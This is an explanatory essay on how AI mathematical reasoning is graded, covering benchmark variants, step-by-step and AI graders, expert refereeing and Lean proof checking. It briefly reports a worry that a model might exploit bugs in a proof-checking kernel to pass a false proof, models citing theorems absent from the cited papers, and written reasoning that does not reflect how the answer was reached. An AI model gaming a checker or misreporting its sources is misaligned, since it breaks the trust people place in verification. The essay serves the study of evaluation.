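In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, wrote that to his knowledge o3-mini couldn't solve a single recent olympiad problem. He also tried it on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition and thought it did worse than he had in ninth grade.

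One of them concerns a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive whole number exactly once? The answer is yes. The grasshopper can always jump to a distant unvisited number, then back to the smallest number it has missed. It can then jump far away again and make the shortest jump it hasn't used yet. If each distant number is large enough, no number or length repeats, and the grasshopper eventually covers them all. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader solved the problem, but o3-mini consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong.

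Matolcsi suspected that the main cause was FrontierMath's need for answers that a computer can check. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He thought the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. FrontierMath's creators had tried hard to avoid this, but he suspected that many of their problems had turned out the same way. His other reason was that, by OpenAI's figures, o3-mini solved 28 percent of the problems in the third tier, then the hardest, barely below its overall score.

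Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. The model was often good at using the extra time to catch and correct its mistakes. Matolcsi called this an interesting update but thought many of his points still stood. Longer reasoning could explain much of the gap between 32 and 11 percent. But it's unclear whether the same model would have written good proofs with that much time, because OpenAI didn't report olympiad results for it.

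Later evidence partly supported Matolcsi. FrontierMath's problems have ratings for the background knowledge, careful work and creativity they require. In an Epoch AI podcast from January 2026, the researcher Greg Burnham said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background or careful work, but that its results did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

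Litt, the guest, suggested a reason. A person who doesn't know a fact has to work out that it might be true and then prove it, whereas a model that has memorized the literature can just recall it. The same question can therefore test reasoning in a person and knowledge in a model.

Models soon improved at proofs as well. Litt said on the podcast that basically every leading model had reached gold-medal standard on the latest olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. FrontierMath scores also rose quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

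GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the short-answer problems but only 3 percent on the Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the latter as 68 conjectures that a model has to prove or disprove in Lean. No person had solved these conjectures, so the drop in score doesn't measure the difference between giving answers and writing proofs. But once a model gets nearly every short-answer problem right, the test can no longer measure how much further its abilities go.

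### Changing the question

Testers use variants of a question to catch remembered answers and methods that work only on the original. Which shortcuts the variants catch depends on what the tester changes. In the moving-point problem from Mang and colleagues, changing the number of rounds from six to five would have exposed the model's faulty method, but changing it to twelve and moving the point would not have.

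In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's school math problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but the strongest models at the time did only slightly worse, which suggests that they were not simply repeating remembered answers.

A second kind of change, adding irrelevant details, reduced accuracy more, by as much as 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The models had probably learned to use every number in a school problem, and changing only the values would not have revealed this.

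For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote two variants of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The first could be solved by the original method, while the second looked similar but needed a different one. On the second kind, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini was about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems. The researchers found that models sometimes applied a familiar method without checking that it still worked. Some of the drop may also be because problems that need a new method can be harder.

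### Being right every time

Repeated trials can make a test easier or harder to pass by guessing, depending on how the tester counts them. GPT-5 Pro attempted the original Tier 4 twice, under slightly different conditions, and solved six of the 48 problems each time. It solved eight different problems in all, four of them in both runs. Its score is 17 percent if one success per problem is enough, but 8 percent if it has to succeed both times.

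Requiring a model to answer correctly on every attempt filters out lucky guesses that vary from one attempt to the next. It doesn't catch a faulty shortcut that gives the same correct answer each time, like crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. It can also reject good work, because a model may find a sound but difficult argument on one attempt and miss it on the next.

That objection is weaker for easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated trials with variants on questions that most people can answer. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

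Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes an exam of 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variations. Of the 18 models tested, the five best were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries and got at least one right answer in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they passed an average of only 86 percent of families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 percent.

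Errors were spread unevenly. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 answers right (four tries at each of four questions) only about 61 percent of the time. The models did so much more often, which suggests that their mistakes were concentrated in certain families.

These results are better evidence about reliability than about guessing. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so many failures probably came from misreading a picture rather than from faulty reasoning. The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86 percent therefore doesn't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

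### Using a solution to solve other problems

Pólya's rules for judging a claim by its consequences can also be applied to a solution. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, used this idea to mark answers to research-level problems without an answer key. Their method has three steps:

1. Show a model the hard problem together with one proposed solution.
2. Ask the model to solve related problems whose answers are already known.
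3. Score the proposed solution by the share of those problems that the model gets right, averaged over many attempts.

One of their problems comes down to counting the "left cells" of a certain group, the pieces into which it divides. The correct answer is 11,504. One AI solution recognized that it had to count the cells, but confused their number with the number of the group's irreducible representations, which are its building blocks in another sense, and answered 170. A related problem involves the same count for a different group, for which the researchers know the answer. A model that repeats the mistake will get that one wrong too.

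The researchers tested the method on problems written by mathematics faculty, with four correct and five incorrect AI solutions to each. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B rated the solutions directly, the one it rated highest was correct 67 percent of the time. Using the same model to score solutions by their consequences raised that to 76 percent.

The researchers then examined 112 incorrect solutions that the model had rated highly as a judge but that scored badly on their consequences. Of these, 71 percent skipped steps that a reader would need. A polished argument with a gap can look convincing, but it gives a model little help with the next problem. A solution with a miracle step should score badly for the same reason.

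The related problems can't be too easy or too hard. Good and bad solutions score the same if the model can solve the related problems without help or if those problems are far beyond it. On a set of contest problems, direct judging picked a correct solution 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the new method. Suitable problems are also expensive to write. The researchers paid about $600 for each hard problem with its related problems and solutions.

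A high score shows that a solution is useful on the chosen problems, not that it is sound. For example, a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the repeated digit would help a model simplify 26/65 and 19/95 correctly, even though the method is invalid.

### When the answer is a working program

In programming, the equivalent of a right answer is code that passes a set of tests, but a faulty program can pass them too. For example, if the tests for a function that recognizes primes use only numbers from 8 to 120, a function that checks only for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 will pass.

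Tests can also fail correct programs, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Benny similarly lost marks for writing 2/4 when the answer key had 1/2.

SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of AI programming, had this problem. It gives a model a reported bug from a real software project and runs tests on the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore pass by remembering the original fix, while a model that found a different, equally good fix could fail.

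FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is closer to process grading, because a maintainer would normally reject code that works only on the tested cases. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

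### Questions that a computer can mark

All these techniques need an answer that is easy to check, and many questions don't have one. Epoch AI also runs a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a program can often check only one side of a question. For example, it can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists.

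In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems, one about surfaces with many singularities and one about knots, because their checking programs did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Litt said in the podcast that some areas of algebraic geometry have no questions of the required form. A high score on short-answer problems is therefore weak evidence of ability in those areas.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Burnham argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who do better than the AI.

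Adding more variants doesn't guarantee that a shortcut will fail. A pupil who crosses out the 6s in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, and the same method works for 166/664, 1,666/6,664 and every longer fraction in the pattern. A teacher who varied only the number of 6s would never find the mistake from the answers. Changing another digit would usually expose it, but the teacher would have to think of doing that. A teacher who read the pupil's working would see the mistake on the first question.

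## Checking the reasoning step by step

To mark the working, a process grader splits a solution into steps, checks each one against the problem and the earlier steps, and rejects the solution at the first false step. Here is a solution to the question of how many primes lie between 90 and 100:

1. Leaving out even numbers and multiples of 5, the candidates are 91, 93, 97 and 99.
2. 93 and 99 are multiples of 3, so they aren't prime.
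3. 91 = 7 × 11, so it isn't prime either.
4. 97 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime.
5. The answer is one.

The answer is right, so an outcome grader accepts it. A process grader rejects it at step 3, because 7 × 11 is 77.

Yeadon and colleagues would mark step 3 as the first error, even though 91 is 7 × 13 and changing one number repairs the solution. They record the earliest false statement whether or not it matters later, because they expected people to agree less about how much each error affected the conclusion. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or some extra justification. AI proofs often contain a minor slip before a serious mistake, so a grader who stops at the first error may miss the serious one.

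Finding the first false step is a standard test for AI graders. ProcessBench (Chujie Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the earliest error in a solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProcessBench showed even strong checkers found this difficult. It also points out that the first step a checker rejects may come after the original mistake. An early error can look plausible and cause a visible contradiction only several steps later.

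### How well people agree

Yeadon and colleagues compared human and AI judgements of the same solutions. The three models in their physics study each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions, 237 in all. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error.

In a pilot, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9 percent on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43.4 percent of the time, or 64.3 percent if a neighbouring step counted as a match. They disagreed most over how to treat approaches that a model tried and then abandoned.

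For the main study, physicists marked 174 of the solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The physicists' labels matched those from the AI debate 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both labels named a step, it was the same step 51 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final label depended on such a decision for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, so another adjudicator might have reached a somewhat different count.

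Most of the 24 errors had little to do with why the answer was right. Eight were in abandoned approaches or were corrected later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the result. The argument failed to support the answer in only two solutions.

One of the two questions asked whether a mute on a violin bridge makes a certain resonance frequency go up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The answer was correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a list lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values were equal, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

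The earlier figure of about 16 percent therefore counts every false statement in a solution with a right answer. Only about 1 percent of the right answers came without a valid argument, though two cases are too few to estimate that rate well.

### When the grader knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight AI models to grade the solutions. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions it rejects and the share of clean solutions it accepts. A grader that marks at random or rejects everything scores 50 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 97 percent of the flawed solutions but also 92 percent of the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy was 52.5 percent. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, rejected 73 percent of the flawed solutions and accepted 96 percent of the clean ones.

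Each model graded the solutions without the correct answer and then with it. The instructions for the second round warned that a solution could reach the correct answer and still contain an error. These are the averages for the eight graders:

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Clean solutions accepted | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| All flawed solutions rejected | 61.9% | 83.6% |
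| Flawed solutions with right answers rejected | 52% | 44% |
| Flawed solutions where the grader found the exact step | 26.1% | 37.9% |

The answer helped the graders reject solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not find errors behind right answers. The drop from 52 to 44 percent could be due to chance, because there were only 24 such solutions.

A grader can score well on this test without reading any reasoning. A grader that only compares final answers with the key rejects 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 77.6 percent, and accepts all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is 88.8 percent, higher than the average for the eight models with the key, but it misses all 24 flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

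To test how much the graders relied on the answer key, the researchers gave seven of them false keys. When a false key matched a solution's wrong answer, the rejection rate for these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact error without a key, but in 98 of them it accepted the solution when given a false key that matched the wrong answer.

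The researchers also paired clean solutions with answer keys that contradicted them, which raised the rejection rate by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the new rejections, the grader marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, even though the researchers had found nothing wrong there.

False keys also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 while choosing their questions. If a model's answer contains the same mistake as the key, a grader who trusts the key is less likely to notice it.

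One precaution is to have the grader commit to a verdict before seeing the answer key. This gave the highest rate of finding the exact faulty step, 41.8 percent, but graders still withdrew some correct objections once they saw that the final answer was right.

Showing the graders one step at a time, with later steps hidden, lowered their average balanced accuracy from 63.7 to 61.4 percent. One difficulty is that false alarms add up across steps. If a grader has a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each good step, independently of the others, it will reject about 18 percent of sound ten-step solutions.

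### What an imperfect grader adds

If a process grader checked only the solutions that an outcome grader had accepted in this study, it would check 154 right answers. Of these, 130, or 84 percent, have clean reasoning.

Suppose the process grader rejects half of the flawed solutions and a fifth of the clean ones. It then rejects 12 of the 24 flawed solutions and 26 of the 130 clean ones. Of the 116 solutions it accepts, 104 are clean, or about 90 percent.

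The odds that a solution is clean start at 130 to 24. Grading multiplies them by the share of clean solutions accepted divided by the share of flawed ones accepted, which here is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The average AI grader in the study did worse. Without the key, it would raise the clean share to about 88 percent and discard about 45 clean solutions. With the key, it would reach about the same share but discard only about 32.

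Whether this is worthwhile depends on the purpose. A developer may not mind losing 26 good solutions if it is easy to generate more, but failing 26 candidates for sound work would be a serious problem for an examiner.

### Grading with a marking scheme

Examiners usually mark written proofs against a rubric. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-Bench, a set of tests with problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part has 400 problems with short answers, and another has 60 that require a proof. Experts mark each proof from 0 to 7. The guidelines suggest 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for nothing useful.

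Models from 2025 did much better on the short answers than on the harder proof problems. Grok 4 got 73.1 percent of the short answers right but earned only 18.6 percent of the marks on those proofs, while a version of Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0 and 65.7 percent. The two parts use different problems, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

The researchers also built an automatic proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and the marking guidelines for each problem. Across 14 models, its average marks had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 for the easier proof problems and 0.93 for the harder ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together.

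Models did much worse when they had to grade single proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. Given 1,000 solutions to sort into four categories of roughly equal size, the best grader, o3, matched the experts only 54 percent of the time.

Part of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose a grader is typically off by 2 marks on a proof, and is as likely to be too generous as too strict. Over 30 proofs most of these errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only about 0.4 marks. Such a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable about any one proof. Luong and colleagues give both the averaging and the missing guidance as reasons for the weaker results, but the comparison doesn't show how much the marking scheme alone contributed.

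Even with a marking scheme, the automatic grader sometimes missed errors in the overall logic of a proof and sometimes penalized correct solutions for taking an unusual route. The researchers recommend using it alongside human graders when individual marks matter.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues tested newer models on more advanced mathematics. People with doctoral-level training marked 888 AI-written proofs of university problems, and the researchers asked models to grade the same proofs. They also compared each model's explanation with the experts' to see whether it had identified the real errors:

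| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. Testing graders only by their verdicts is also outcome grading. It counts these rejections as successes, and so overestimates how well the graders check proofs.

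The graders also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated ordinary omissions, equivalent wording or harmless notation as errors. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, more than twice as many as GPT-5.5.

These figures probably understate how well the models would grade ordinary proofs, because the researchers removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which an AI checker gave inconsistent verdicts.

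Models' skill at writing proofs was only weakly correlated with their overall skill at grading them, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on 31 doctoral-level problems used in both tests. Better proof writers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78, but some were too strict with valid ones.

Training on expert judgements helped. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a specialist grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs. They had it check each proof eight times and accept only those that passed every time. On 94 proofs held out of training, it accepted 79 percent of the valid ones and rejected 85 percent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63 percent of the valid proofs and rejected 80 percent of the invalid ones.

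Requiring all eight checks to pass lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. If the checks had made independent mistakes, the share would have fallen to about 19 percent. The grader must therefore have rejected mostly the same valid proofs each time, and repeating the checks can't correct those mistakes.

### Expert referees and research problems

Often only a few specialists can check a solution to a problem from current research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten such problems, posted in February. The mathematicians who set them had solved them but had not published the solutions, so no model could have learned the proofs. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system. The organizers set no formal grading scheme and noted that human experts would have to assess the proofs. According to *Humans outperform AI at this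 highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the organizers did not officially verify the results.

The second round, in June, had formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, with 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust another specialist to correct it without checking the correction afterwards.

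Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven, because some solutions were borderline between minor and major revisions.

The referees rejected one solution that a grader looking only at the verdict would have accepted. The problem asked for a proof or disproof that a certain random process has at most one long-run distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it does, but its proof used a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set of cases. According to the organizers, a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate.

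On another problem, the same system cited a theorem from an earlier paper that, in a referee's words, "exactly matches the theorem it was asked to prove", but the paper contained no such theorem. The solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, so a grader who scored them by the share of valid steps would rate them too highly.

This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days, which comes to about a day and a half of expert time per solution if all of them worked both days. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each. More elaborate systems cost far more, and one ProofCouncil solution that the referees rejected cost $951. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

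First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, 30 reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 in total. The organizers also introduced negative marks for incorrect solutions, to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered rather than answer it wrongly. Examiners have used negative marks to discourage guessing on multiple-choice tests, but here a lucky final answer does not protect a system from losing marks, because the referees read the proof.

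### When the written reasoning isn't the real reasoning

Even a perfect process grader can check only what the model wrote. Yeadon and colleagues cite 2023 studies by Tamera Lanham and colleagues and by Miles Turpin and colleagues as evidence that written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. In the earlier example from Anthropic, Claude worked out its steps only after settling on the answer.

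A valid proof establishes its conclusion however its author came to think of it. The First Proof organizers quote Henri Poincaré on this point: "It is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover."

An argument added after a guess matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer. In the earlier example of two kinds of pupil, those who reasoned soundly got 90 percent of questions right and those who guessed got 25 percent. Suppose that one in five solutions that look sound are really guesses with an argument added afterwards. After reading a sound-looking solution, the examiner should expect the pupil to have only a 77 percent chance of getting the next question right, since 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77.

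That is still well above 25 percent, so imperfectly faithful reasoning can be useful evidence. Models also tend to perform better when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that the steps often contribute to the answer. A tester can look for more direct evidence by giving the model variants of the problem. If the model uses the method it describes, it should usually succeed on variants where that method works. Success doesn't prove that the description is faithful, however, because a different method might work on them too.

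### What strict marking can miss

Strict marking can also reject valuable work. Euler's first solution of the Basel problem would fail at the step where he factored the sine function as if it were a polynomial, even though his answer was right and he had strong evidence for it.

Graders can avoid some of this by writing their rules carefully. Yeadon and colleagues let a model propose an approach, test it and give it up without penalty, but they counted a false statement made along the way as an error, even if the model corrected it later. A grader who wants to encourage exploration could ignore corrected errors, or mark only the final write-up.

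Partial credit also helps, although graders may give little of it. Under the IMO-Bench guidelines, a solution with some relevant results but no proof typically gets 1 mark out of 7. In the second First Proof round, ProofCouncil made real progress on a geometry problem and clearly marked its proof as unfinished. One referee found some of the problem author's own ideas in the solution, but it was still graded as a reject.

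A probability problem in the same round shows both the value and the drawback of strict marking. Several weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p, so the average total of the kept weights is p. The problem was to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

Mathematicians suspect that this holds for every p up to 1/3, but even those who posed the problem had proved it only for p up to 10^(−46). ProofCouncil proved it for some values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and showed that it fails for all other values between 1/3 and 1. The referees asked only for minor revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have proved it for every p up to 1/3, but their proofs relied on results that the cited papers did not contain, and the referees rejected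 both.

If the suspicion is correct, an outcome grader would score the two rejected solutions higher because they give the complete answer. The referees preferred the incomplete solution because it proved its claims. They were right to, since they were judging what the systems had established, but the unproved answer might still help a mathematician decide what to try to prove next.

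## Proofs checked by computer

The two rejected proofs in that probability problem relied on results that the cited papers didn't contain, and it took specialist referees to notice. A program that checks formal proofs would not have accepted those citations, because it lets an author use an earlier result only if the result has a formal proof or the author declares it as an assumption.

Checking proofs by computer removes most of the conflict between outcome grading and process grading. The grader still marks a single outcome, whether the program accepts the proof, but the program does so only if every step is valid. Marking is automatic and objective, like comparing a number with an answer key, and the author can use any valid method, however unusual. The solution that counted the primes between 90 and 100 would fail at the false step 91 = 7 × 11.

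### A small proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a small example, which can be written like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any p and q, if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The second line is the proof. It takes h, a proof of "p and q", splits it into h.left (a proof of p) and h.right (a proof of q), and combines them in the opposite order.

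Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every proof, confirms that h.right proves q and h.left proves p. If the author forgot to swap them and wrote ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, Lean would reject the proof even though the statement is true, because it would contain a proof of p where a proof of q is needed.

Few people write long proofs in this much detail. Most use tactics, which are programs that fill in steps automatically, or ask an AI model to write the proof. The kernel checks whatever a tactic or model produces, so these can use heuristics or guess, and only the kernel has to be correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that this check protects against accidental bugs in tactics.

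### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Maier adds that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints the statement in Lean, which is short, unlike the proof. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have long understood. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

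This statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work behind the statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote the statement to suit this proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, with "full confidence" that it was correct. The certification answers four questions:

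| Question | Answer for this proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements and found that they matched |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

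Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's servers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, and that both Lean's kernel and an independently written one accepted the proof. In Sutherland's tests, the fastest checker took just over three minutes on a large computer. Yates (2026) observes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof.

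On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a shorter version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A human referee would have had to start reading again. Rubinstein reran the checks, and six kernels accepted the short version after five hours.

Establishing the result did not require anyone to follow how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's account of the discovery, in which Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The checkers used none of this, so the result of the check would mean the same if the main idea had come from a lucky guess.

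Even if nearly all earlier claimed proofs were faulty, a new one can be trusted if it passes a sufficiently reliable checker. Suppose only one claimed proof in 1,000 is sound. If a referee accepts every sound proof but also one faulty proof in 20, an accepted proof has about a 2 percent chance of being sound. If a checker accepts every sound proof but only one faulty proof in a million, the chance is 99.9 percent.

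### Could the checkers be wrong?

That calculation assumes the checker's mistakes are accidental, but someone who wants a false proof to pass could look for a bug in the kernel and write a proof that exploits it.

AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen a model try this unless told to.

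Breitner responded by working with Claude on con-leche, a kernel with its own formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. However, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that translating con-leche into machine code could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in another programming language, Rust, because the same error is very unlikely to occur in both. Con-leche and several other kernels accepted the Riemann proof, so if the proof were faulty, all of them would have to have missed the fault.

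The rules of Lean's logic could also contain a contradiction, which would make every statement provable. But *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they could contain one only if there were also one in ordinary set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets.

### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

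A mistake that makes the formal statement false would come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, when subtracting natural numbers would give a negative result, Lean returns 0 instead, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone could therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from the collection of Erdős problems. Every step of the proof was valid, but the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle proved it.

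The researchers also searched five sets of Lean problems used to test AI models, including several versions of some sets. They found 398 defects that a computer could confirm, such as false statements and conditions that contradict each other. One problem asks for the whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

It gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. This formula misses the solution x = 1, y = 4. There u = 2, so x + u√3 is about 4.46, which lies between two consecutive powers of 2 + √3, about 3.73 and 13.93. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives 2 + √3 for this solution. The Lean version added a second mistake by not defining u.

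Such defects can raise or lower test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems and gave both versions to two AI models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. In another set, scores fell after people repaired statements that had been too weak.

A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Lean code is still valuable where it does cover the main result. Three of the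 papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Even a correct statement can be hard to check. The formal classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The best evidence for them is that the proof works. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof would still work if a definition were too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

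### Hidden assumptions

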